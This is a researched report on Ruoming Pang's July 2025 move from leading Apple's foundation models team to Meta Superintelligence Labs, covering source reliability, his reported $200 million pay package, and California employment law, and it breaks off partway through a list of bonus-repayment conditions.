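# Ruoming Pang's July 2025 move from Apple to Meta Superintelligence Labs

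## Pang, Apple's AI team and Meta's new lab before July 2025

In July 2025 Ruoming Pang, the engineer who ran the Apple team that builds the company's large language models, left to join Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Meta had gathered its AI work into this division a week before the news of his move broke. Meta gave him a package worth more than $200 million over several years, according to a Bloomberg report, carried by The Japan Times, that cited unnamed people who knew the terms. He left Meta for OpenAI in February 2026.

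### Pang's career

Pang comes from Shanghai and earned his first degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He then earned a master's in computer science at the University of Southern California and a doctorate at Princeton in 2006, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). USC Viterbi, the California university's engineering school, calls him an alumnus in *AI talent race* (2026), which partly confirms the master's degree. He worked at Google from July 2006 to August 2021, according to The Org's *Ruoming Pang*, and was a principal software engineer when he left. He moved to Apple that month and rose to senior distinguished engineer.

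Profiles disagree about where in Google Pang worked. Observer says he spent roughly 15 years at Google DeepMind. This cannot be right, because Google created that unit in 2023, two years after he left, by merging its Google Brain research group with the London lab DeepMind. IQ.wiki's *Ruoming Pang* places him at Google Brain while he worked on speech recognition, which is plausible, though a wiki is weak evidence. He could not have spent the whole period there, because Google started the group only in 2011, and the same profile says he worked from 2012 to 2017 on Zanzibar, the system that decides who may open which file across Google's services. It is safest to say that he spent 15 years at Google, probably some of them at Google Brain.

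### What his team built: the basic terms

Pang's job at Apple was to make foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) treats the term as another name for "base model", the general model before anyone has customised it.

Such a model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A language model starts with more or less random parameters and acquires useful ones in pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software computes an error for each prediction, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave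 to the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of one gives an error of zero. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to the next batch of text. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but does not follow instructions well until it is trained further on worked examples and people's ratings of answers.

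This arithmetic needs special chips. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does far more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Google designed the tensor processing unit (TPU) for the narrower set of operations AI models use most, and first used it in its own data centres in 2015. AXLearn, the open-source training software that Apple developed while Pang ran the team, works with several kinds of chip.

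Distillation improves a small model, the "student", by training it on the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". In a common version, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that followed in the text. The idea goes back to a 2006 paper, and the name to 2015. The student is usually weaker than its teacher, but it needs less memory and computing power to run.

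Apple wants some of its models to run on a phone, so they have to fit in the phone's memory alongside everything else. USCC gives Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, as an example of a small language model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, it takes up 7.6 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of a phone with eight. Engineers therefore keep on-device models small and store each parameter in fewer bits, accepting some loss of ability. In return, the model works without a connection, and the user's data can stay on the phone. A server model runs in a data centre and can be many times larger, but the phone has to send the request and wait for the answer. Apple uses both kinds, and its server model runs on a system it calls Private Cloud Compute.

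### Where the models team sat inside Apple

Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, the AI features in its operating systems, in June 2024. The features include summaries of emails and web articles, Priority Notifications, and Genmoji, which are emoji that users create by describing them. They run on the Apple Foundation Models (AFM), which the AFM team built. At its developers' conference in June 2025, Apple presented a new generation of these models and gave outside app makers direct access to the on-device model through the Foundation Models framework (Apple, 2025).

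The AFM team had roughly 100 people, and most of its engineers reported directly to Pang, according to *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* (Gurman, 2025), the Bloomberg story that broke the news. Pang reported to Daphne Luong, who reported to John Giannandrea, Apple's senior vice president for AI. After Pang left, Apple gave the team to Zhifeng Chen and planned to put a layer of managers between Chen and the engineers.

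Giannandrea had lost much of his authority by then. Apple Intelligence had been poorly received, and Apple had repeatedly delayed new features for Siri, its voice assistant. Earlier in 2025 Apple took Siri away from him, along with robotics, the Core ML software for running models on Apple devices, and other teams close to consumer products. He kept the research arm. Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, and Mike Rockwell, who led engineering for Siri, now ran most of the AI strategy.

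The AFM team's models were supposed to power a new Siri, but the people in charge of Siri worked in a different part of the company and had no obligation to use them. Gurman reports that the new leadership was considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic for Siri, while Apple also kept working on a version that used Pang's models. He also reports that these discussions had hurt the team's morale in the weeks before Pang left. Some of the new features that Apple showed in June 2025 already relied on partners, including OpenAI and Google.

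### Llama 4 and the trouble at Meta

Meta had money and computing power, but its models had fallen behind. On 5 April 2025 it released two models in its Llama 4 family, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger third one, Behemoth. Llama is Meta's series of language models, which outsiders can download and modify. Meta claimed in its launch announcement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Maverick outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across a broad range of tests. It also cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version".

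LMArena is a website where visitors enter a question, compare answers from two unidentified models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 percent of their match-ups. The model that scored 1417 soon turned out not to be the one Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a version customised to suit human preferences, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The customised version gave long answers with heavy formatting and many emoticons. The downloadable version ranked much lower, behind Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, mostly models that were no longer new, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark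 rankings*.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* also includes some points in Meta's defence. LMArena had no specific rule against customised versions, Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, and a vote among strangers is not a very meaningful test of a model. These points excuse only how Meta reported the score, not how the downloadable Maverick performed. The Decoder also found that the Llama 4 models did well on standard tests but struggled with long texts, even though Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. In a January 2026 interview that Finviz relayed, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called Llama 4 a "disappointment" that "wasn't amazing at anything".

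Meta kept delaying Behemoth. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had pushed the release from June to "fall or later" and that senior executives blamed the team behind Llama 4, according to Fortune (2025). Meta had never publicly committed to a date. The Journal also reported that the company was considering "significant management changes" in the group responsible, and Meta's shares fell more than 3 percent that day, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta first responded by splitting its AI organisation in two, with Connor Hayes in charge of products and Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel jointly in charge of a unit called AGI Foundations. ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay* reports that Meta hoped smaller units would move faster and that several key engineers had already left.

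That arrangement lasted about a month. By 10 June, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was assembling a new team of about 50 people and had rearranged the headquarters to seat them near his office. RetailWire's *Mark Zuckerberg, ‘Frustrated’ by Llama 4, Assembles Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Team* (2025) repeats this detail from CNN, which drew on New York Times and Bloomberg reports citing anonymous sources. Meta's actions over the following three weeks fit this account well.

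### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

On 12 June Meta announced that it was investing in Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale supplies workers who label images, help prepare training data for AI models and test the results. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company, a price that valued Scale at over $29 billion, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). Observer gives the stake as 40 percent, which looks like a slip. The stake carries no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale remained independent, with Wang on its board. O'Brien compares the deal with earlier ones in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon hired the leaders of AI start-ups without formally acquiring the firms.

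Meta had also tried to buy whole companies, but the search start-up Perplexity AI and Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both turned it down. It then hired Daniel Gross, who had founded Safe Superintelligence with Sutskever. Meta reportedly put billions of dollars into the venture capital firm of Nat Friedman, an AI investor and former chief executive of the software site GitHub, to recruit him.

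Zuckerberg announced the new division to staff on 30 June, in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. MSL combined the existing Llama and product teams and FAIR, Meta's long-standing research group, with a new lab to work on the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and head of the division. Friedman would lead MSL with him and run products and applied research. Gross joined shortly afterwards.

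Zuckerberg's stated reason in the memo was that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he wanted Meta to bring a personal version of it to everyone. On an investor call a month later (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025), he defined superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". He argued that Meta was well placed to build it because it could afford more computing power than smaller labs and knew how to run products for billions of people. In the memo, he did not criticize Llama 4, and he promised versions 4.1 and 4.2.

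He was blunter in September, when he told the newsletter Sources, in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, that he "didn't feel like we were on the trajectory that we needed" to reach the frontier, so he had decided to step back and build a new lab. This second explanation is more convincing. It matches the order of events since April and, unlike the talk of superintelligence, explains why Meta put outsiders in charge of teams it already had.

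Zuckerberg also wanted "the smallest group of people who can fit the whole thing in their head", according to a remark quoted by the writer M.G. Siegler. He thought the cost of recruiting them was small compared with Meta's total investment. Meta expected to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, up from $28 billion in 2023. If a handful of people decide whether that money produces a good model, very high pay for each of them can look cheap.

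The memo named 11 new researchers and engineers. Seven had come from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from the voice start-up Sesame. Zuckerberg described eight of them as having worked on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Meta had not yet released a reasoning model, though its main rivals had. None of the 11 came from Apple, but Zuckerberg told staff to expect more arrivals in the coming weeks. Bloomberg reported Pang's move on 7 July.

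## What the news reports of July 2025 established

Pang ran the team that built Apple's AI models, and Meta hired him. The news broke on Monday 7 July 2025, and Meta confirmed the hire that day. These facts are firm, but the rest of the July coverage, including claims about his pay, his reasons for leaving and the mood in his team, relies on unnamed sources. Much of it comes from two Bloomberg stories, which other outlets repeated, sometimes inaccurately.

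### Bloomberg's two stories

In the first story, Gurman wrote that Pang was leaving and that Meta had offered him "tens of millions of dollars per year". He attributed both claims to "people with knowledge of the matter", who withheld their names because the move was unannounced. He cited "other people" for two further Meta hires, Yuanzhi Li of OpenAI and Anton Bakhtin of Anthropic. He cited "people close to the team" for the names of four engineers who might become managers under Pang's successor, Zhifeng Chen.

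Gurman had several sources, some of them close to the AFM team, but he did not say how each of them knew what they told him. Someone at Apple could know first-hand that Pang had resigned and who would replace him, but would normally learn about Meta's offer only from Pang or from gossip. The claim about morale is even harder to check. Gurman wrote, without citing a source, that Apple's talks about using outside models had soured "some of the morale" in the team. The claim presumably came from the same people, but he did not say how many engineers felt that way. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg poaches top Apple AI exec for Meta’s 'superintelligence' team* left out the "some" and said that the possible shift to outside models had reportedly hurt the team's morale.

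On Wednesday 9 July Gurman and his colleague Riley Griffin reported the larger figure, more than $200 million over several years. The copy in The Japan Times again cites "people with knowledge of the matter", who this time did not want to be named discussing unannounced pay details. They said Meta had given its other major recruits similar packages. Gurman and Griffin also reported that Apple had not tried to match the offer, a detail that must have come from someone on Apple's side or Pang's. 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes the story's passage on the mix of salary, signing bonus and shares. That passage describes Meta's packages for MSL recruits in general, not Pang's own contract.

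AppleInsider presented the second figure as a revision of the first, but the two are compatible. For example, $200 million over four years is $50 million a year, which is "tens of millions". Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because Gurman worked on both stories and may have used the same sources.

### When Meta confirmed the hire

Some outlets wrote that Meta declined to comment on the hire, and others that Meta confirmed it. Each account was accurate at a different time that day. Bloomberg sells its stories to other publishers and keeps revising them after publication, but the copies on other sites are often not updated. At least three versions of Gurman's first story are still online.

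The copy on Fortune's site is timestamped 6:21 pm New York time on 7 July. It says that Meta declined to comment and that Apple and Pang had not yet responded. A longer version, NDTV's *Setback For Apple, Top AI Models Executive Quits To Join Meta* (2025), still says that Meta declined to comment, but adds background on Zuckerberg's recruiting, including his habit of hosting candidates at his homes in Silicon Valley and Lake Tahoe. The version on Advisor Perspectives (2025), a website for financial advisers, is almost the same as NDTV's except for one sentence: "Meta, later on Monday, confirmed it is hiring Pang."

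That sentence settles the matter because it accounts for the earlier refusal, which the two older versions record, and gives the day Meta changed its answer. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, also reports that Meta confirmed the hire on Monday, as does Quartz. Neither quotes a Meta spokesperson, so both may have relied on Bloomberg's revised text and can't be counted as separate confirmations.

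The older wording stayed in circulation for days. Fortune China's *苹果智能再遭挫折* (2025), a Chinese translation of Gurman's story that appeared on 9 July, still says that Meta declined to comment. Business Today's *Apple's AI chief Ruoming Pang jumps ship to join Meta's Superintelligence team* (2025) said that neither company had officially confirmed the news. It was last updated at 8:58 am Indian time on 8 July, or 11:28 pm on Monday in New York. Meta could have confirmed the hire in the last half hour of the day, but Business Today was more likely working from an early version.

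According to Bloomberg, Meta confirmed only that it was hiring Pang and said nothing about his pay. TechRepublic's *Zuckerberg Spends Big*, written after the $200 million figure came out, noted that Meta had not disclosed his title. TechRepublic also wrote that Meta had completed the hire within a week, a detail not in the July versions of Gurman's first story or the published opening of his second.

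The move became public on 7 July 2025, when Gurman wrote that Pang "is departing". Later that week, 9to5Mac wrote that he had already left. Neither report gave his last day at Apple or his first day at Meta, so "July 2025" is a safe date for the move, but the exact day is less certain.

### Who had sources of their own

OODA Loop's *Meta Hires Top Apple AI Expert, Continuing Zuckerberg’s Recruitment Push* reproduces the Wall Street Journal's report, which credits Bloomberg with having the news first but also cites "a person familiar with the hire." That person could also have been a source for Bloomberg's Mark Gurman. Since Meta confirmed the hire, the Journal's source is mainly of interest for the pay. The source put Pang's package "in the tens of millions of dollars" without saying over what period. This agrees with Bloomberg if it was a yearly figure, but if it was the total, it is far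 below the $200 million that Bloomberg reported two days later.

AppleMagazine's *META SNAGS APPLE'S AI CHIEF IN TALENT WAR* (2025) overstated this evidence. It referred to the Journal's one person as "sources" and described the package as worth tens of millions "annually", a word the Journal had not used.

Reuters had no source of its own on Pang. Its report, published in The Daily Star as *Apple's top AI executive Ruoming Pang leaves for Meta, Bloomberg News reports* (2025), credits Bloomberg in the headline and first sentence. Meta and Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The report cites "a source" for a separate claim, that Alexandr Wang would lead Meta's new division. Bloomberg reported "tens of millions" a year, but Reuters and Business Today both wrote "millions".

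The $200 million figure has even less independent support. Shibu, 9to5Mac, TechRepublic and AppleInsider all took it from Bloomberg, so their articles don't corroborate it. Bloomberg may well be right, since Gurman correctly reported the hire before Meta confirmed it. But his sources could have known more about the resignation than about the contract.

### What the people involved said

None of these July stories quotes Pang. Neither he nor Apple responded to Bloomberg's requests for comment, and Apple did not immediately respond to Reuters.

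Apple published one document that bears on Pang's role, a technical report on its models by Ethan Li and colleagues (2025), released on 17 July, ten days after the news broke. The report lists Pang and Chen among its many authors. This is better evidence that Pang worked on the models than any unnamed source, because it comes from the company that employed him. The list does not show who was in charge, and the evidence for that comes from the press. Bloomberg, the Journal and later reporting from China all described Pang as the head of the team.

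Zuckerberg spoke about his recruits in general in an interview with The Information, a technology news site. Outlook Business' *Zuckerberg Says Autonomy & Access to Compute Power, Not Pay* reports that he called reports of nine-figure signing bonuses "inaccurate". He said researchers wanted more GPUs per person and the freedom to build new infrastructure. The Information explained that firms such as OpenAI sometimes run short of Nvidia chips for developing new models, and that Zuckerberg implied Meta could give each researcher more computing power.

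His denial of large signing bonuses does not contradict Bloomberg's report about Pang, because Bloomberg had described packages that consisted mostly of shares. His explanation of why people came is plausible for a researcher who needs large experiments, but he was also trying to attract more recruits, and a chief executive has good reason to say that people join for the work. His account is not evidence of what Pang wanted.

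### Why Pang left

Gurman did not say why Pang left, but he reported a very large offer and an unhappy team in the same article, and readers could connect the two. Chen Jiahui gave a fuller explanation in an article for 36Kr, a Chinese technology news outlet. KrASIA, 36Kr's English-language partner, adapted the article as *Trapped by silence*.

According to 36Kr's unnamed sources, Pang was frustrated that Apple would not let his team show its work. When he asked to publish results, his superiors Daphne Luong and John Giannandrea did not respond, so he appealed to Craig Federighi, the head of software engineering, who refused. One source said that Federighi allowed AI research to be released only if it shipped in a product. The same source thought Federighi would rather people said Apple was bad at AI than that it built bad AI services. The team also had to keep shrinking its models to run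 on Apple's own chips, and Federighi reportedly admitted in an email to Pang that this forced large compromises.

36Kr's account adds to Bloomberg's reporting and is the most specific about Pang's motives. It is consistent with what Gurman reported about the team's position, since the people who controlled Siri and the software were outside Pang's chain of command. It also suggests why a senior engineer might consider an outside offer, which a pay figure alone does not explain.

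There are reasons for caution. KrASIA attributes the account of Luong's and Giannandrea's silence to emails "reviewed by sources", so 36Kr was relying on other people's descriptions of them. KrASIA dates Pang's last appeal to 12 July, "just before his departure", but by then Meta had confirmed the hire and 9to5Mac had written that he was gone. He may still have been working out his notice, but that is an odd time for a final appeal. He had already accepted the Meta job, so the response to that appeal cannot have been why he took it, though earlier refusals could have been.

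Apple's technical report came out five days after this supposed refusal, with Pang's name on it, which contradicts KrASIA's statement that the team's work "never saw the light of day". The story of the refusal could still be true. The report covers models that Apple was putting into its products, so publishing it would be consistent with the rule that 36Kr's source described, and Pang may have wanted to release something else.

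The article also makes mistakes about facts that are easier to check. It describes the $200 million as an annual package and dates the start of Apple Intelligence to 2023, a year before Apple introduced it. It puts the AFM team at about 80 engineers, while Bloomberg reported roughly 100 people, though the two may have counted differently.

KrASIA concludes that Pang left both for money and because he felt unappreciated, which is a sensible guess. Without a statement from Pang, there is no way to tell how much each reason mattered, or whether Meta's computing power and Apple's interest in outside models also played a part.

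### How his rank and his team changed in the retelling

Gurman described Pang as Apple's "top executive in charge of artificial intelligence models". Some outlets used titles that left out "models" and so implied a much bigger job. The Daily Star's headline over the Reuters report called him "Apple's top AI executive", as did TechRepublic. Business Today and AppleMagazine called him "AI chief" in their headlines, although both described his job correctly in the text.

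Pang was two levels below Giannandrea, who was Apple's head of AI until he announced his retirement in December 2025. Calling Pang the AI chief wrongly suggests that Apple lost the person who set its AI strategy, when he was in charge only of making the models. His departure could still be a serious loss, and Gurman called it the most significant in Apple's AI ranks since work on Apple Intelligence began.

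The other error appeared in Fortune five months later. In *Apple is experiencing its biggest leadership shake-up since Steve Jobs died*, Smith (2025) wrote that Pang had left for Meta and "took about 100 engineers with him", but gave no source. Smith or someone he relied on almost certainly mistook the size of the team Pang had managed for the number who left.

Gurman reported, in a story Fortune also carried on its site in July, that "several engineers" had told colleagues they planned to leave soon, for Meta or elsewhere. He also wrote that Tom Gunter, one of Pang's top deputies, had left in June, before Pang did. The story rules out a hundred people leaving with Pang at the time of the move, because Apple would not have planned a new layer of managers under Chen if the engineers had gone. Some of Pang's engineers did follow him out of Apple in the months afterwards.

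## The pay package: what the $200 million consisted of

The $200 million was the total value of a package, mostly in Meta shares, that Pang could collect in full only by staying for several years. Neither Meta nor Pang has published the contract, so its exact split between cash and shares, its dates and its targets remain unknown.

### Salary, signing bonus and shares

MSL recruits received a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares worth the most. Shibu and MacRumors' *Meta Offered Apple AI Executive Over $200 Million to Leave* both say Pang's own package had this mix. That goes a little beyond Bloomberg's report but is a reasonable inference.

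Salary was probably a very small part of the package. Lutz (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* that software engineers at Meta can earn up to $480,000 a year in base salary. Four years at that rate come to $1.9 million, less than 1 percent of $200 million. Meta may have paid Pang well above its usual scale, but even with a salary five times as high, the bonus and shares would have made up more than 95 percent of the package.

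A signing bonus is money, usually cash, paid when someone joins a company or soon after. Bloomberg reported that Meta might pay a larger one to a recruit who had to give up a valuable stake in a start-up. Nairametrics (2025) describes such bonuses more broadly, as compensation for shares lost at any previous employer. That could have applied to Pang, since Apple pays its senior engineers partly in shares that they lose if they resign. No report gives the size of his bonus.

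TweakTown's *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* treats the whole package as the bonus in its headline, but the article lists a salary and shares within the same $200 million and describes the shares as the biggest part. The distinction affects how much Pang took with him when he left Meta after about seven months, because he would have received a signing bonus early on but most of the shares only by staying.

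### The conditions on the shares

Technology companies usually pay in restricted stock units. Each unit is a promise to hand over one share on a set date if the employee still works there. The company normally converts a dollar amount into a number of shares at the starting share price, and the employee then gains or loses as the price moves.

Bloomberg's sources said that much of the money in MSL packages depended on meeting performance targets and staying at Meta for years, according to a summary by the investor site TipRanks. Recruits might not get all of it if they left early or if the stock did badly. The Donut's *How Meta is structuring its AI mega-deals* (2025) gives company growth as an example of a target. 21CTO's *Why Meta Is Offering Over $200M to Top AI Engineers* reports that Meta often required its share price to rise by a minimum percentage over certain years. 21CTO is a weak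 source, and it does not say that Pang's contract had such a clause.

A price target would have made the package much riskier, because an employee can stay the full term and still get none of the shares that depend on the target if the share price misses it. Ordinary stock units lose value when the share price falls, but the employee still gets the shares.

Reports also disagree about how long the shares took to vest. The Donut reports that four years was typical, while Nairametrics reports that many grants ran longer. According to The Decoder (2025), Wired reported that some offers included shares that vested immediately. Meta may well have offered different terms to different people. Bloomberg specified only "several" years for Pang.

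The $200 million works out to $50 million a year over four years, or $40 million a year over five. Either amount fits the "tens of millions" a year in Gurman's first story. The yearly figure would reach $100 million only if the package ran for two years.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented because the real schedule is unpublished. Salary aside, suppose Meta gives an engineer a $20 million signing bonus and $180 million in shares. At a share price of $720, the grant is 250,000 shares. They vest evenly over 16 quarters, so the engineer receives 15,625 shares every three months, worth $11.25 million at that price.

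An engineer who leaves after seven months has passed two vesting dates and keeps 31,250 shares, worth $22.5 million, but forfeits the other 218,750, worth $157.5 million. Including the signing bonus, the engineer leaves with $42.5 million before tax, about a fifth of the advertised $200 million.

The table shows the effect of a 20 percent change in the share price, assuming the change happens before the first vesting date and the price then stays constant. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

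| Share price | Shares received by month seven | Total, bonus kept | Total, bonus repaid in full | Shares forfeited | Total after four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $576 (down 20%) | 18.0 | 38.0 | 18.0 | 126.0 | 164.0 |
| $720 (unchanged) | 22.5 | 42.5 | 22.5 | 157.5 | 200.0 |
| $864 (up 20%) | 27.0 | 47.0 | 27.0 | 189.0 | 236.0 |

For someone who leaves this early, whether they have to repay the bonus matters more than the share price. Repaying it costs $20 million, while a 20 percent move in the share price changes the total by $4.5 million.

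Other terms would change the result even more. Some companies set a "cliff", usually of one year, before any shares vest. With a one-year cliff, the engineer in the example would leave with no shares. If a large block of shares vested on the first day, as Wired reported for some offers, the engineer could leave with far more than $42.5 million. The reported total and the length of Pang's stay are therefore not enough to calculate what he earned at Meta.

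### How the package compares with other people's pay

9to5Mac wrote that the offer reportedly exceeded the pay of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Cook made $74.6 million in 2024, which Shibu breaks down into $3 million in salary, $58.1 million in stock awards, $12 million in incentive pay and $1.5 million in other compensation. Pang's $200 million covers several years, however, and at $40 million to $50 million a year, his package was worth between a half and two thirds of Cook's 2024 pay.

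The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025) puts Cook's pay at $63 million. Apple reported a similar figure for 2023, so the article probably used that older number.

Bloomberg had made a narrower comparison. According to the Japan Times' copy of its story, Apple did not try to match the offer because it far exceeded what the company paid any leader other than Cook. The offer was also higher on a yearly basis. Apple's proxy statement to shareholders valued the 2024 pay of its other top executives at about $27 million each. To match Meta, Apple would have had to pay Pang far more than the senior vice president two levels above him was likely to earn, and other engineers could then have asked for the same treatment. Apple has not given a reason itself, so this explanation rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

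Meta was willing to depart from its own pay scale for Pang. Most of the officers whose pay it has to publish, including its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, have earned between $20 million and nearly $24 million a year, according to the TechCrunch article *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*. Pang's package was worth about twice that, and more than twice the $17.1 million that The Philadelphia Inquirer gives as the median pay of chief executives at S&P companies in 2024.

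### The dispute over $100 million bonuses

The argument about Meta's offers began three weeks before Pang's move became public. On 17 June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother's podcast that Meta was making "giant offers" to many people on his team. CNN (2025) reported his claim that these included $100 million signing bonuses. Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Trying to Poach OpenAI Employees With ‘Giant’ $100 Million Offers* quotes him more fully, adding "more than that comp [compensation] per year". Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

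Altman's words literally describe a $100 million bonus followed by more than $100 million every year. Siegler thinks Altman more likely meant that an offer passed $100 million once the yearly pay was added to the bonus.

Bosworth responded at a staff meeting on 26 June, and The Verge reported his remarks from a leak. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*, objecting to the suggestion that Meta was making such offers to "every single person". He told staff that Meta was paying a premium to fill a small number of leadership roles, and that the terms were "all these different things" rather than a sign-on bonus.

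Bosworth rejected Altman's account of how many people got the offers and in what form, but he did not deny that some packages reached nine figures. According to Wired's account of the meeting, summarized in the newsletter article *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he said that some new hires had been offered $100 million in total compensation. Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI for Meta, also publicly disputed Altman's claim of a $100 million signing bonus (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*).

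Wired then reported larger packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, citing several people with direct knowledge of the deals. It counted at least ten such offers from Meta to OpenAI staff. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said this was false and that others had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages "all over the place", but he did not give the correct numbers.

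OpenAI and Meta each had a motive to shade the truth about the offers. Altman wanted his staff to think of Meta as a place people joined for money, and Meta had thousands of existing engineers who might ask why they earned so much less. The offers seem to have been large enough to worry OpenAI, whose chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that executives were "recalibrating" pay.

None of these statements were about Pang. Altman was talking about OpenAI's staff, and Stone was answering Wired, a week before Bloomberg reported the size of Pang's package. Still, a $200 million package, mostly in shares, for someone who had run a team of about 100 is consistent with Meta's public position, since Bosworth described a premium for a few leaders.

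### Other reported offers

The Decoder (2025) placed Pang's package "somewhere in the middle" of Meta's reported offers. Newspapers mostly learn about the extraordinary offers, so this ranking is weak evidence of how his pay compared with that of everyone at MSL.

Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) lists several of Meta's offers. Matt Deitke, 24, got a deal worth $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times. Up to $100 million could come in the first year. Deitke had left a degree at the University of Washington and worked on the Molmo models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported the largest offer, to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier spent 11 years at Meta. It could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Shibu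 (2025) also reported that August.

| Recruit | Reported value | Period | Average per year | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | More than $200 million | Several years | $40–50 million, if four or five years | Accepted |
| Deitke | $250 million | Four years | $62.5 million | Accepted |
| Unnamed recruits (Wired) | Up to $300 million | Four years | Up to $75 million | Meta disputes the figure |
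| Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | Up to $250 million | Refused |

The $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch was a ceiling that assumed top bonuses and very strong growth in Meta's share price. He turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed pay, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which drew on the Journal.

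In September 2026, Andrew Tulloch told colleagues that he was leaving Meta, having delayed his departure until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant (Albergotti, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026). He went to Anthropic to work on making models train and run more efficiently (InternetUA, *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic*, 2026). Alexandr Wang was still Meta's chief AI officer in October 2026 (Witman, *A 44-minute call and a memo*, 2026).

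### What Meta has told investors

Meta does not name Pang in its financial filings. US rules require a listed company to publish individual pay for its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers. Pang was not an executive officer, so Meta did not have to publish his pay, even if he earned more than those executives.

Meta's public statements confirm that its AI hiring was expensive, but they discuss the cost only in general terms and don't show what any one person was paid. When it reported results in July 2025, Meta told investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of growth in its 2026 expenses, after infrastructure, because it was adding technical staff in priority areas and would be paying people who joined during 2025 for a full year. In January 2026 it forecast total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for the year and again named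 pay for technical staff as the second-largest cause of growth.

Meta's later results also provide little information about AI pay. Meta (2026) reported costs of $51.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $30.7 billion a year earlier. More than half of the increase came from general and administrative costs, which rose by about $11 billion, rather than from AI salaries. Meta had agreed to an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

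Meta's quarterly research and development costs, which include computing and most engineers' pay, rose 32 percent to $20.1 billion, according to *Meta Platforms (META) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026), from the data site Who Reports Today. A package worth $50 million a year costs $12.5 million a quarter, or about 0.06 percent of that total, far too little to identify in the accounts.

From January 2027, Meta will also be able to pay employees in a new class of non-voting stock, according to its *Schedule 14C* (2026), an October notice to shareholders. Companies owned by the joint holding group of Zuckerberg and his wife have about 56 percent of the votes, and paying staff in non-voting shares avoids diluting those votes. Pang left Meta long before this change, so it does not affect his package.

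### Why unvested shares matter so much in California

Apple, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California, where an employer cannot stop an engineer from joining a competitor. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add an exception for narrowly drawn restrictions on former employees. Since 2024, section 16600.5 has extended the ban to contracts signed in other states and allowed workers to sue employers who try to enforce them. Departing engineers still may not take trade secrets.

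An employer can instead make leaving expensive, for example by demanding the signing bonus back. California restricted this too, with a law known as Assembly Bill 692, which applies to contracts made on or after 1 January 2026. Section 926 of the Labor Code now bans most terms that require workers to pay their employer when they leave. It allows repayment of an up-front bonus only under several conditions:

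- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement, and the worker has at least five business days to consult a lawyer before signing it.
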